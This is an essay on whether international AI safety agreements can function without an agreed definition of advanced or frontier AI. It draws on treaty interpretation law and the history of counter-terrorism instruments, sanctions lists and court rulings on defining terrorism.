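# Can International AI Safety Regimes Function Without an Agreed Definition of Advanced AI?

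## What a definition does in an international agreement, and why advanced AI lacks one

An international agreement that restricts something dangerous normally has to identify it, for example by distinguishing a banned weapon from similar civilian technology or a crime from lawful conduct. Governments now face this task with advanced AI, a loose term for the most capable artificial intelligence systems. They have held summits on the safety of these systems since November 2023, when they met at Bletchley Park in Britain. The declaration from that meeting describes the systems loosely and contains no precise test for which ones count.

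States run working international regimes against terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and cybercrime even though the central term in each is undefined or disputed. The same is true of the oversight of dangerous biological research. Whether an AI regime could also function without an agreed definition depends on what purpose the definition would serve and whether something else could serve it.

### The jobs of a definition

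The most obvious function of a definition is to set scope. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) describes a task force that the New York City Council set up in 2017 to examine the city's use of "automated decision systems". The group soon stalled over what the phrase meant, and one city agency objected that the definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. Over eighteen months, the task force narrowed its goal from addressing how the city used such systems to deciding which ones should face oversight at all.

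A treaty's wording can also be too narrow. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a bombardment system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, on a strict reading, putting them in orbit. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the episode to illustrate "governance misspecification", in which drafters pick a term to stand in for their real concern and the term fails to match it.

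A definition also lets those bound by a rule know that it applies to them. For AI, they need to know early, preferably before they have paid to train a model. Without that notice, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the same institute, some companies comply out of caution with duties they do not have, others break the law unintentionally, and the public pays for the litigation.

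A government may sincerely comply with an agreement under its own reading of a term and still appear to another state to be cheating, so the definition has to refer to something outsiders can verify. Definitions also affect extradition and evidence sharing, which often depend on dual criminality, the rule that a state helps only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. If the two countries define the crime differently, a request can fail even though both want it to succeed.

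Finally, a definition limits abuse, because a government can stretch a vague term to cover its political opponents or a competitor's industry.

A single definition does not have to do all of this. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined "dual-use foundation model" in two ways. The first definition described broadly trained models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The second, used for reporting, covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It was to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. The first definition set out the purpose, developers could tell from the threshold whether they had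 to report, and the department could revise the conditions to keep the scope current.

### The competing terms

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, which covers material only up to 2023, collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Four of these terms matter most here.

"General-purpose AI" is the broadest term. It covers systems that people can adapt to many tasks, including tasks their designers did not anticipate, and many of these systems are harmless. The European Union built part of its AI Act on this term.

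"Frontier AI" is narrower and has at least three meanings. The first covers any model trained with enough computation, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). One proposal in the review sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and another at 2 × 10²⁴, a fiftyfold difference. The second meaning depends on how a model compares with the best existing ones, and the third on whether it has particular dangerous capabilities, whatever its size or rank. A modest model trained on biological data could qualify under the third meaning but not the other two.

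The review lists some twenty definitions of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. One requires reasoning across many domains, "much like the human mind". A stricter one requires the ability to perform every task that a human can. Another replaces tasks with a picture of the world "vastly more accurate than that of a human" in the domains that matter for competition over resources. The definitions of superintelligence all place it beyond human ability but differ on how far. One requires only that a system be significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, while another suggests a gap like that between humans and insects.

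Governments have mostly used the term "frontier AI", and have defined it loosely or not at all. The Bletchley declaration of 2023 described it as highly capable general-purpose models, and some potentially harmful narrower systems, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers accepted a role in managing the risks of frontier models and named two capabilities that could make those risks severe: meaningfully helping non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They did not define a frontier model, but planned to identify risk thresholds and define the dangerous capabilities,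 with proposals to come before the next summit, in France. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

Sixteen organisations, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed voluntary commitments at Seoul with a definition close to the one from Bletchley. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in the policy archive AGORA, describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, this covers only the leading model and its equals. A firm whose best model trails slightly would have no frontier model, and a system that led the field in spring may drop out of the category by autumn even though it can still do everything that worried people.

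### Why the line is hard to draw

Advanced AI is hard to define partly because ability seems to come in degrees. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) reviews a long dispute on this point. Some researchers report that certain abilities appear abruptly as models grow, such as a benefit from reasoning in written steps at around 10²³ FLOP. Others answer that the jump is partly an artefact of measurement, and that continuous scores show steadier progress. Any threshold in a treaty is a convention if progress is smooth, but if the jumps are real, smaller training runs may not predict them, and the drafter cannot know beforehand where to put the threshold.

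The most advanced models also keep changing. Regulators must keep updating a definition that compares models with the current best, and such a definition stops covering older models that remain harmful. Definitions based on fixed technical traits become outdated too. O'Shaughnessy gives the example of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, whose influential definition covered systems that produce "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". That wording arguably left out systems that generate text and images, and the drafters of the EU's law had to add "content".

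The definition also affects which countries bear the burdens of an agreement. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reports a finding by Murdick and others that the definition of AI research affects which metrics are used to compare countries, and so which country appears to be ahead. The stakes are higher once the term carries legal duties. If a threshold is set just above a country's best model, the country has no new duties for the moment, but a slightly lower threshold would expose its industry to inspection. Existing laws that rely on training computation already use different thresholds. Some of the disagreement over the definition is therefore probably about who bears the burdens, and better drafting will not settle that part.

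### How law copes with uncertain words

Jonas Schuett, whose criteria the same review adopts, says a legal definition should avoid over-inclusion (covering things that do not carry the risk) and under-inclusion (missing things that do), and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Precision and flexibility conflict, and lawyers have long described the choice between them as one between rules and standards. With a rule such as "No faster than 50 kilometres an hour", the legislator decides in advance what is allowed. A standard such as "Drive with reasonable care" leaves most of that decision to whoever applies it later.

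International law contains many standards. Papić (2021), in *In Defense of Uncertainty*, cites the promise of "fair and equitable treatment" in investment treaties and the clauses in human rights treaties that allow restrictions "necessary in a democratic society". Judges and arbitrators have given both phrases usable meanings; the European Court of Human Rights, for instance, reads the second as a test of proportionality. But this requires a court, and most applications of international law don't have one. Even a court's ruling may not settle a dispute. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that Hungary and Slovakia had both acted unlawfully in a dispute over dams on the Danube and told them to negotiate a solution in line with their treaty's objectives, but both went back to their old positions.

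Rules also have borderline cases. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. His example was a ban on vehicles in a public park, which plainly covers automobiles but may or may not cover roller skates or a toy car. The same is true of treaty terms. Everyone accepts that Poland is a "state", but Vatican City is a harder case, as D'Amato (2010) observes in *Purposeful Ambiguity as International Legal Strategy*. Doubt about some cases does not make the whole word doubtful, so a treaty may not need a perfect definition.

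Lon Fuller answered Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park with a case that Frederick Schauer retells in the *New York University Law Review*. Suppose some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is doubtful that the ban was meant to cover it. A similar case in AI might be a very large model that a government institute trains only to test safeguards. "Frontier AI" has a further problem that "vehicle" lacks, because even its clear cases change over time. Today's clearest example of a frontier model will be a borderline case fairly soon.

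Some uncertainty is deliberate. Papić distinguishes vague rules, which contain no ready answer to the question at hand, from ambiguous ones, which have several meanings. Diplomats choose ambiguity when they want a common text but disagree. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the UN Security Council called on states in Resolution 2249 to take "all necessary measures" against Islamic State in Syria and Iraq. Diplomats usually understand those words as permission to use force. But the Council did not authorise force, and governments with different legal grounds for their military action could all vote for the text.

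The legal scholar Thomas Franck argued that the more determinate a rule is, the harder it is for a state to justify breaking it. Papić answers that indeterminate rules accommodate disagreements that would otherwise prevent any regulation. She adds that they keep states arguing in legal terms, which she values more than agreement on each interpretation. Her defence is persuasive where everyone can see the conduct in question, as with air strikes or a dam, but it is weaker for AI because developers train models inside private data centres. An argument about whether a rule covers a model cannot be settled if only one side knows what the model can do.

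### Meaning supplied later

Parties that leave a treaty term undefined can still settle its meaning later, under the rules of interpretation in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a term in good faith, giving it its ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. If the parties intended a special meaning, that meaning prevails, which is how a treaty's own definitions take effect. The interpreter must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement. Under Article 32, the interpreter may consult the drafting history to confirm a reading, or to determine the meaning when Article 31 leaves it obscure or leads to an absurd result.

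The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the details in conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). A later agreement on meaning need not be legally binding, and a decision by a conference of the parties can embody one if it expresses agreement in substance. Silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. Later practice can also help show that the parties wanted a term's meaning to evolve, which would suit a term like "frontier AI". Both articles also apply as customary law, so they apply to the United States, which signed the convention but never ratified it.

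The conduct of companies does not count as practice for this purpose, so the industry's definition from Seoul would carry weight in a treaty mainly through how states used it. The Commission also presumes that parties applying a treaty are interpreting it, not amending it. Practice can narrow or widen a term, but replacing the term requires an amendment.

How much this helps depends on whether a definition is absent, disputed or vague. The Seoul ministers' text has no definition, and neither does an influential UNESCO document on AI, which, O'Shaughnessy notes, concentrates on the effects of AI systems instead. Later practice could supply a meaning, although "frontier AI" barely has an ordinary meaning to start from. AGI and superintelligence have rival definitions. The Vienna method does not resolve that disagreement, because it requires a common understanding that the parties know of and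 accept, and two governments that each apply their own definition do not create one. The companies at Seoul, like the governments at Bletchley, agreed on a definition but left it vague. Vagueness is the easiest of the three problems to fix, since the parties share a starting point and can ask somebody to decide the borderline cases. Diplomats who dispute whether a definition must precede negotiation, as they have for years over autonomous weapons, may have any of these three situations in mind.

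### Five substitutes

When no definition is available, states have found other ways to decide what a rule covers. The simplest is to list the acts, substances, experiments or persons concerned. Anyone can read a list and see what is included, but it misses anything that appears after it is written. Drafters can add a residual clause that extends the list to comparable unlisted items, but this makes the rule's scope less clear.

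In case practice, courts, committees or designating bodies decide case by case what a rule covers. Designation means declaring that a named person, group or model falls under the rule. This approach adapts well but needs an institution that the parties trust. A functional test depends on a thing's purpose, use or effect, regardless of its name or composition. Such a test can outlast several generations of technology, but it is hard to verify because inspectors can measure a chemical more easily than they can establish what someone intends to do with it.

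When a definition uses a measurable proxy, the parties count something convenient that stands in for the real concern. This makes verification much easier, as long as the quantity tracks the concern. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", starting with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Because ordinary computers kept getting faster, officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the controls still became steadily worse at keeping computing power from adversaries, and may have ended up harming American industry.

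Finally, states can let each national legislature define the term and agree only on what they owe one another when a case arises. This attracts signatories because no government has to give up its own definition. But it offers the least protection against a government that defines the term to suit itself, and cooperation fails wherever two national definitions do not overlap.

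## Terrorism: treaties on specific acts, national definitions and lists of names

Counter-terrorism law relies on nearly all of these substitutes at once, because states have tried and failed to define terrorism since the 1920s. Saul (2021), in *Defining Terrorism in International Law*, argues that the obstacle is political, since a treaty can define anything its parties want. Ben Saul is an international lawyer at the University of Sydney and, since 2023, the UN's special rapporteur (an independent expert) on human rights and counter-terrorism. He says governments already share a basic idea of terrorism as criminal violence meant to intimidate a population or to coerce a government or an international organisation. They disagree about whether the word should also cover violence by states and self-determination movements, and about how it applies in war, where international humanitarian law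 already regulates violence.

### Early attempts at a definition

The problem began with extradition. Many nineteenth-century treaties let a country refuse to hand over a person whose offence was political, so an assassin who crossed a border could often escape trial. In 1856 Belgium made the killers of heads of state extraditable whatever their motives. Other countries copied the clause, but the wider exemption survived. In 1934 a Macedonian separatist's attack in France killed King Alexander of Yugoslavia and the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou. Italian courts refused to extradite the fugitive suspects because they considered the offence political.

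The League of Nations responded with a convention in 1937. It defined acts of terrorism as criminal acts against a state that were "intended or calculated to create a state of terror" in the minds of particular people or the public, and it listed the acts that governments had to make crimes. The definition was circular, and some participants in the drafting objected that "a state of terror" was ambiguous and open to abuse. The convention also left the exemption for political offences in place, even though that exemption had caused the crisis, because many governments wanted to keep discretion over extradition and asylum. Only India, then under British rule, ratified the convention, and it never entered into force.

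States came close again in 1998, when they met in Rome to create the International Criminal Court. The draft statute contained three crimes of terrorism: violence against another state meant to create terror, any offence under six existing treaties, and indiscriminate violence with weapons such as firearms and explosives. Thirty-four states spoke in favour of including terrorism and 23 against. Many of the opponents considered terrorism a serious crime but wanted a clearer definition first, while some delegations feared that including it would politicise the court. The conference left terrorism out and recorded its regret that states could not agree on a definition. India now wants a planned treaty on crimes against humanity to cover terrorism, according to IANS's *Terrorism should be considered crimes against humanity* (2026).

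States have agreed more easily on wording that has no legal consequences. In a 1994 declaration, the UN General Assembly condemned criminal acts meant to provoke a state of terror "for political purposes", and it has repeated that wording regularly since. The declaration created no crime and no duty to extradite. The Bletchley description of frontier AI is similarly non-binding, so governments' acceptance of it is weak evidence that they would accept the same words in a binding treaty.

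### The dispute over the comprehensive convention

India proposed a comprehensive convention against terrorism in 1996, and states have been negotiating a draft since 1999. By 2002 they had agreed on most of its 27 articles, including the definition. Under the draft, a person commits an offence by unlawfully and intentionally causing death, serious injury, serious damage to property, or damage likely to lead to major economic loss. The purpose must be to intimidate a population or to force a government or international organisation to act or refrain from acting. Prosecutors would not have to prove a political motive, and a suspect could not avoid extradition by calling the offence political.

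The negotiations stalled over who would be exempt. The draft follows an earlier convention on terrorist bombings in leaving the activities of "armed forces" during an armed conflict to humanitarian law. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), a bloc of 56 states by Saul's count, wants to exempt the "parties" to a conflict instead and to mention "foreign occupation". Suppose a member of an armed group attacks an army post in occupied territory. If "armed forces" means only state militaries, the draft would treat the attacker as a terrorist but exempt the soldiers who shoot back, whereas the OIC's wording would exempt both.

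Saul considers much of this amendment unnecessary. The Geneva Conventions already use "armed forces" for non-state groups as well as armies, and occupation is already a form of international armed conflict. The drafters could remove any doubt by writing this into the convention. He is more concerned that the word "parties" might also exempt civilians who take up arms without belonging to an organised force. Such fighters may be more likely to attack other civilians because they are under less discipline. He also criticises the original exemption because it covers everything that armed forces do in a conflict, including deliberate attacks on civilians. Prosecutors could still charge those responsible with war crimes, but would lose the stronger investigative powers that terrorism laws often provide.

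States also disagree about soldiers in peacetime, for example when an army helps to police a protest. The draft exempts official military activities that international law "governs", while the OIC would exempt only those "in conformity" with it. If soldiers unlawfully fired on the protesters, the shooting could be treated as terrorism under the OIC's wording, but the draft would leave it to other rules. The difference matters because individuals are not always criminally liable when a state breaches international law, but they would be for breaching the convention.

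The larger disagreement behind both clauses concerns self-determination. Speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement in 2023, Iran told the United Nations that states should not equate terrorism with the struggle of peoples under colonial rule or foreign occupation. Okaz's *مجموعة «التعاون الإسلامي» تدين الإرهاب وتشدّد على احترام سيادة الدول* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Saudi Arabia, speaking for the OIC, called on states to complete the convention while distinguishing terrorism from legitimate struggle. India also wants to complete it but rejects that distinction. Its delegate said in October 2026 that nobody can separate "good" from "bad" terrorism and that nothing justifies targeting civilians, according to IANS's *India calls for early adoption of international pact against terrorism* (2026).

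The talks are now mostly repetition. They take place in a working group of the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee. The group met twice in 2024. Its chair, from Sri Lanka, reported in the United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* (2024) that a "brief discussion" of the draft had followed his overview. The text before the group contained Articles 1, 2 and 4 to 27, but not Article 3, which covers exemptions. The chair also offered his own definition, drawing on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which treats certain struggles against colonial domination and occupation as international armed conflicts.

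The group again met twice in 2025. Some delegations thought a treaty conference premature because states still differed on key concepts, according to the United Nations summary of that session. The committee then adopted a resolution, without a vote, recommending another working group for 2026. The United Nations record of the 2026 session shows that the committee debated terrorism from 5 to 7 October, again with a mandate to set up a group "with a view to finalizing the process", a phrase it had also used in the two preceding years. *Pakistan Lost Control of Terrorism It Created* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) covers an Indian reply to Pakistan in the same committee that week.

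In July 2026 the General Assembly urged states to "make every effort" to adopt the convention. Prokerala's *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India* reports that the appeal was part of a review of the UN's counter-terrorism strategy, which passed by 140 votes to 3. The United States, Israel and Argentina voted against it. States had adopted all the earlier reviews unanimously, but the United States insisted on a vote because it considered this one "bloated, outdated and lacking focus".

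The stalemate shows that negotiators can agree on a definition and still have no treaty because they cannot agree on whom to exempt. Talks on an AI agreement could stall in the same way over whether to exempt military systems, even with a good definition of a frontier model.

### Treaties on particular acts

From the 1960s, while they could not agree on a general definition of terrorism, states wrote treaties against the methods that terrorists commonly used. There are now 19, covering acts such as hijacking, hostage-taking and attacks on ships. Most avoid the word "terrorism". The 1970 Hague Convention on hijacking, for instance, applies to anyone on board an aircraft in flight who unlawfully takes control of it by force or threats, so a court does not have to decide whether the hijacker is a terrorist or a freedom fighter.

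Under most of these treaties, each party must make the act a crime in its own law and give its courts jurisdiction over certain cases that happened abroad. If a suspect is on its territory, it must either extradite them or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Lawyers call this duty *aut dedere aut judicare*, "extradite or prosecute". It reduces the number of places where a suspect can hide, and it lets a state that dislikes the requesting government hold the trial itself. The duty does not guarantee a conviction, though, and only a few of the later treaties stop states from refusing extradition on the ground that the offence was political.

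Saul judges that this approach has produced working cooperation and enabled states to suppress much terrorism. Cybercrime law uses a similar list of offences. The weakness of the terrorism list is that states add to it only after a new kind of attack has frightened them. None of the 19 instruments makes it a crime to attack people with small arms, one of the most common methods. During the Mumbai attacks of 2008, gunmen shot travellers at a railway station, which no treaty in the series covered. They also took hostages elsewhere in the city, and the treaty on hostage-taking could apply to that.

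The list is also over-inclusive. Some of the treaties serve broader aims, such as aviation or nuclear safety, and many cover private as well as political violence. Someone who hijacks an aircraft to escape a personal debt commits the same treaty offence as a hijacker from an armed group. This does little harm as long as the treaty only makes hijacking a crime, but it becomes a problem if another law uses the list to decide who is a terrorist.

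The 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism needed a general clause as well as a list of offences, because a donor may give money before anyone has chosen a method of attack. The convention makes it a crime to fund any offence in the treaties named in its annex. The general clause extends this to funding any other act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians, or others taking no active part in an armed conflict, when the act's purpose is to intimidate a population or to compel a government or international organisation.

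The general clause covers attacks with small arms, but it criminalises only their financing. Someone who knowingly paid for the shootings at the Mumbai station would commit an offence under the convention, even though no comparable treaty made the shootings themselves an offence. The convention also allows treaties to be added to its annex once enough of its parties have joined them, so the list can grow without a renegotiation of the whole text. A state that has not joined a listed treaty can declare that the treaty does not count in its own case, so no state has to accept indirectly a treaty it has rejected.

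### Resolution 1373 and the national definitions

Few states had ratified the financing convention when al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. Seventeen days later, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind all member states. The resolution required them to make terrorist acts serious crimes under their own laws, suppress the financing of terrorism and deny terrorists safe haven. It did not define terrorism, so each government had to decide which acts counted.

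In *The Legal Black Hole in United Nations Counterterrorism*, an essay for the Global Observatory, Saul calls this omission "tactically brilliant". The Council considered the matter urgent, and its 15 members would probably not have agreed on a definition. Even if they had, other governments might have rejected it and implemented the resolution badly. Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador at the time, summed up the Council's attitude: "What looks, smells and kills like terrorism is terrorism." Most governments were content to define terrorism themselves.

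National laws therefore differ on basic cases. Suppose a rebel group in a civil war attacks an army barracks while obeying the laws of war. In Britain and Australia this can count as terrorism, because it is political violence meant to coerce a foreign government. Some EU states exclude such acts from their terrorism offences. In *R v Gul* (2013), the UK Supreme Court found that international law does not stop a country from applying its terrorism laws to armed conflict. Saul objects that such laws give rebels less reason to spare civilians, since the rebels count as terrorists whichever target they choose.

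Regional treaties do little to bring definitions of terrorism closer together. Saul finds that some of them extend terrorism to acts that threaten the "stability" of a state or the "honour" of individuals. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's convention combines terrorism with separatism and extremism. The Arab, African and OIC conventions exempt liberation movements fighting for self-determination, without making clear that they may not attack civilians. These regional treaties were easier to negotiate than the UN draft because their members already agreed with one another, but they wrote the global disagreement into separate regional laws.

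The Council did not give its own view of terrorism until Resolution 1566 in 2004, after criticism from human rights bodies. The resolution's non-binding wording sets three conditions that must all be met. The perpetrator must intend to cause death or serious injury, or take hostages. The purpose must be to provoke terror, intimidate a population, or compel a government or international organisation to act or refrain from acting. The act must already be an offence under one of the counter-terrorism treaties.

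The last condition makes the definition precise, because states negotiated those offences carefully and anyone can look them up. The conditions on intent and purpose exclude someone who hijacks a plane over a personal debt. But the definition has the same gaps as the treaties, so it leaves out a massacre with rifles. It also leaves out attacks that damage power stations or financial systems without hurting anyone.

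Saul finds little sign that Resolution 1566 has influenced national laws. He also finds little evidence that the Council, or the UN body that monitors compliance with its counter-terrorism resolutions, has pressed governments to narrow their definitions to match it. Timing probably contributed, because many governments had passed new terrorism laws in the three years since Resolution 1373 and a recommendation gave them no strong reason to reopen the debate. If states want a common definition to shape domestic laws on AI, they would do better to include it with the duty to legislate than to issue it later as guidance.

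Governments are also unsure what others expect of them. The UN's monitors assess each country's laws but seldom publish the results. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, can list a country as high-risk, which may damage its economy. A government can therefore face consequences for failing to act against terrorism without knowing the minimum its definition should contain.

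### Sanctions lists

The Security Council also names people and groups that states must act against. It began in 1999 with Resolution 1267, which imposed sanctions on the Taliban for sheltering Osama bin Laden. The Council later extended the sanctions to al-Qaeda and then to Islamic State. Any state can propose a name. A committee of all 15 Council members decides by consensus whether to add it, and every state must then freeze the assets of those listed, refuse them entry and block arms supplies to them.

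The committee asks whether a person or organisation has links with one of the groups under sanctions, for example by financing it or recruiting for it, rather than whether they are a terrorist in general. Banks and border officials need only check the name against the list. Some AI laws give officials a comparable power to designate individual models.

The case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, showed that the method lacked safeguards for the people it listed. The committee listed him in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets under a regulation that copied the UN list. Nobody told him the evidence against him, and he could not appeal to a court or independent body at the UN. He challenged the regulation in the European courts. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the freeze violated his rights to defend himself, to judicial review and to property. It annulled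 the regulation as it applied to Kadi, without claiming any power over the Security Council, and gave the EU three months to correct the faults.

The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the UN committee's reasons and kept him on the list. He sued again and won in 2010. On appeal in 2013, the Court of Justice held that at least one of the reasons for a listing must have a sufficiently solid basis in fact, and that the EU had produced no evidence to support the allegations against him. The UN committee had already removed his name in October 2012, after eleven years. In the meantime, the UN Charter required European governments to freeze his assets, while EU law forbade them to do so without a fair procedure.

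Partly in response to such cases, the Security Council created the office of the Ombudsperson in 2009. A listed person can request removal through the Ombudsperson, who collects information from governments, puts the allegations to the person, and recommends that the committee keep or remove the name. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless every committee member agrees to reject it or one of them refers the matter to the Security Council. Previously, a single member could block a removal.

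This is a real improvement, but it offers less protection than a court would. The Ombudsperson handles only the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list, governments can withhold secret evidence, and the Security Council makes the final decision.

Consensus can also keep people off the list. In 2009, India first sought sanctions against Masood Azhar, the leader of the Pakistan-based group Jaish-e-Mohammed. The committee had already listed his group, but China blocked Azhar's listing until May 2019. China was protecting the interests of its ally Pakistan, and a more exact definition of terrorism would not have prevented this because the word's meaning was not at issue.

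A government that draws up a list alone can act faster, but other states have less reason to respect the list. The United States keeps its own list of state sponsors of terrorism, which includes Cuba. Cuba asked again to be removed in March 2026, arguing that the designation had done severe economic and humanitarian damage. The Non-Aligned Movement's 2023 statement rejected such unilateral lists in general.

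### What the courts have added

Courts have had the most success with the word "terror" in wartime cases, where treaties already prohibit attempts to terrorise civilians. In 2003 the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of civilians in besieged Sarajevo. It took "terror" to mean "extreme fear" and inferred the intention to cause it from what the civilians were doing when his forces fired at them, and from the manner and timing of the attacks. The Special Court for Sierra Leone later convicted defendants of the same crime, in cases that included the mutilation of civilians. Both tribunals had a rule to apply and jurisdiction over the defendants, so they could work with a very simple definition.

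The Special Tribunal for Lebanon was set up to try those responsible for the 2005 bombing that killed former prime minister Rafik Hariri, and it applied Lebanese law. Lebanon's criminal code required a terrorist to use means that create a public danger, "such as" explosives or poison, and Lebanese courts had tended to read this as excluding guns. The tribunal's appeals judges wanted to read the code in the light of international law. In 2011 they declared that customary law, which arises from what states consistently do out of a sense of legal obligation, already contained a crime of international terrorism in peacetime.

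The judges described a crime with three elements: a criminal act such as murder or arson, or the threat of one; an intention to spread fear among the population or coerce an authority; and a connection with more than one country. They relied on 37 national laws, which they considered broadly "concordant", along with UN resolutions, treaties and court decisions.

Saul rejects the conclusion, largely because those 37 laws cover such different things. Iraq's law covers civil war and sectarian strife, Egypt's covers public disorder, Peru's covers subversion of the constitution, and Saudi Arabia's covers violations of honour. The judges mixed laws on domestic terrorism with laws on international terrorism, and criminal definitions with definitions written for other purposes. They also left out about 160 states, whose laws differ even more. Resolution 1566 does not support their conclusion, because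 it covers only acts that are already treaty offences. According to Saul, authoritative national courts have since declined to accept that an agreed international definition exists.

His argument is convincing, because similar words in many national laws do not show a common understanding when the laws apply to such different conduct. The ruling also had little effect outside the tribunal, which had no authority over other courts. A court can settle the meaning of a disputed word only for states that have already agreed to accept its decisions.

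The International Court of Justice took a narrower approach in *Ukraine v. Russia*, decided on 31 January 2024. Ukraine argued that Russia had violated the financing convention by failing to prevent support, including weapons, for armed groups in eastern Ukraine. The outcome depended largely on the meaning of "funds", which the convention defines as "assets of every kind". The Court read this to mean resources provided for their monetary or financial value, which excluded weapons and training. It rejected most of Ukraine's claims under the convention and did not rule on whether the armed groups' attacks were terrorism.

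The Court did find that Russia had breached Article 9 by not investigating information from Ukraine about people suspected of financing terrorism. The duty to investigate arises before anyone has proved an offence, so the Court could enforce it without settling the harder question. The losing side may still contest what such a judgment means. *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* (Fuhrer, 2026) reports that Ukraine accused Russia of giving a distorted interpretation of the ruling at a UN Human Rights Council meeting in March 2026.

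### Cooperation, extradition and abuse

Saul grants that states have passed much valuable law and cooperated a good deal without a definition of terrorism. He says the lack of one has not been an "insurmountable obstacle", but has made cooperation less effective and allowed widespread abuse of human rights.

His argument about effectiveness concerns dual criminality, which can block an extradition when two countries define terrorism differently. The country holding the suspect may also be unable to prosecute, since Resolution 1373 does not oblige it to criminalise the same acts as the other country, and the suspect then goes free. India's UN ambassador made a related complaint in July 2026, saying that the lack of an agreed legal framework had hobbled the fight against terrorism.

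The logic is sound, but it is hard to judge how much differing definitions hinder cooperation. Saul writes that they "may" block it, and he does not name a request that failed for this reason. The Italian refusal of 1934 rested on the exemption for political offences, which is a separate rule. Many terrorist acts are also ordinary crimes everywhere, so a country with no terrorism offence can still extradite someone for murder or causing an explosion. The difficulty is probably greatest for membership, fundraising and other preparatory offences, where the conduct may be lawful unless the group behind it is a terrorist one.

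There is better evidence that broad laws are abused. The Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies' *Vague definitions of terrorism used to suppress peaceful opposition and undermine rights* (2026) notes that UN rapporteurs have for two decades identified vague definitions as a common cause of violations. At the Human Rights Council in March 2026, one organisation cited Tunisia's use of its counter-terrorism law to detain and prosecute political opponents. Alkarama, a human rights group, says that governments have used counter-terrorism cooperation to expel dissidents who sought asylum abroad. In those cases countries cooperated too readily, so a common definition would have to make some requests easier to refuse as well as making others easier to grant.

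Saul proposed such a definition in a January 2026 report to the Human Rights Council (A/HRC/61/52), updating a UN model from 2010. *Defining Terrorism to Respect and Protect Human Rights* (Tlhacoane, 2026) reproduces the wording. The offence requires a serious criminal act that intentionally causes death, serious bodily injury or hostage-taking. The act's purpose must be to provoke a state of terror or to "unduly compel" a government or international organisation. The perpetrator must also have a substantial political or ideological purpose and intentionally cause serious damage to a country or an international organisation.

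The model excludes protest and industrial action not intended to kill or seriously injure, conduct in armed conflict that complies with humanitarian law, the work of impartial humanitarian organisations, lawful official military activities, and acts meant to establish democracy or protect human rights. Its treatment of soldiers' peacetime conduct is closer to the OIC's position than to the draft convention's. Unlike Resolution 1566, the model does not depend on the existing treaties, so it would cover a massacre with rifles.

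India (2026) objected on the day of the debate that the definition was too narrow. Several counter-terrorism treaties recognise that terrorists may aim at extensive destruction or major economic loss, even when nobody has yet died. An attack that shut down a country's power grid or banks could coerce a government and still fall outside Saul's offence. India also opposed requiring a political or ideological motive, which prosecutors would struggle to prove against networks that hide their affiliations. It also argued that the exclusions could legitimise violence.

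The point about infrastructure is strong, particularly for cyberattacks. Saul answers that property damage should count as terrorism only when it is a direct means of killing or injuring people, because a wider rule would include acts that do not deserve the label. Ordinary criminal law can still punish those acts, but it may not provide the international cooperation that a terrorism treaty would.

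Another objection in India's statement helps to explain why the problem has lasted so long. India says that promoting secession affects the core of a state's existence and that governments must deal with it "appropriately". It also leaves oversight of national terrorism laws to each country's highest court. The government that has campaigned longest for a common definition thus wants one that preserves much of its discretion at home. A definition narrow enough to prevent abuse would remove that discretion, which other governments presumably value too.

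A precise definition would also not stop states from accusing their enemies of terrorism. In the same debate, Iran argued that recent attacks on its territory met the elements of Saul's definition, and Ukraine said the same of Russia's conduct. Some human rights organisations told the Council that refining the definition would not be enough, because much of the abuse comes from the special counter-terrorism powers themselves. They pointed to American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, which they said had killed more than 150 people in the name of fighting "narco-terrorism". Saul replied that states should keep organised crime out of their definitions, and that even a correct finding of terrorism can never justify aggression against another state.

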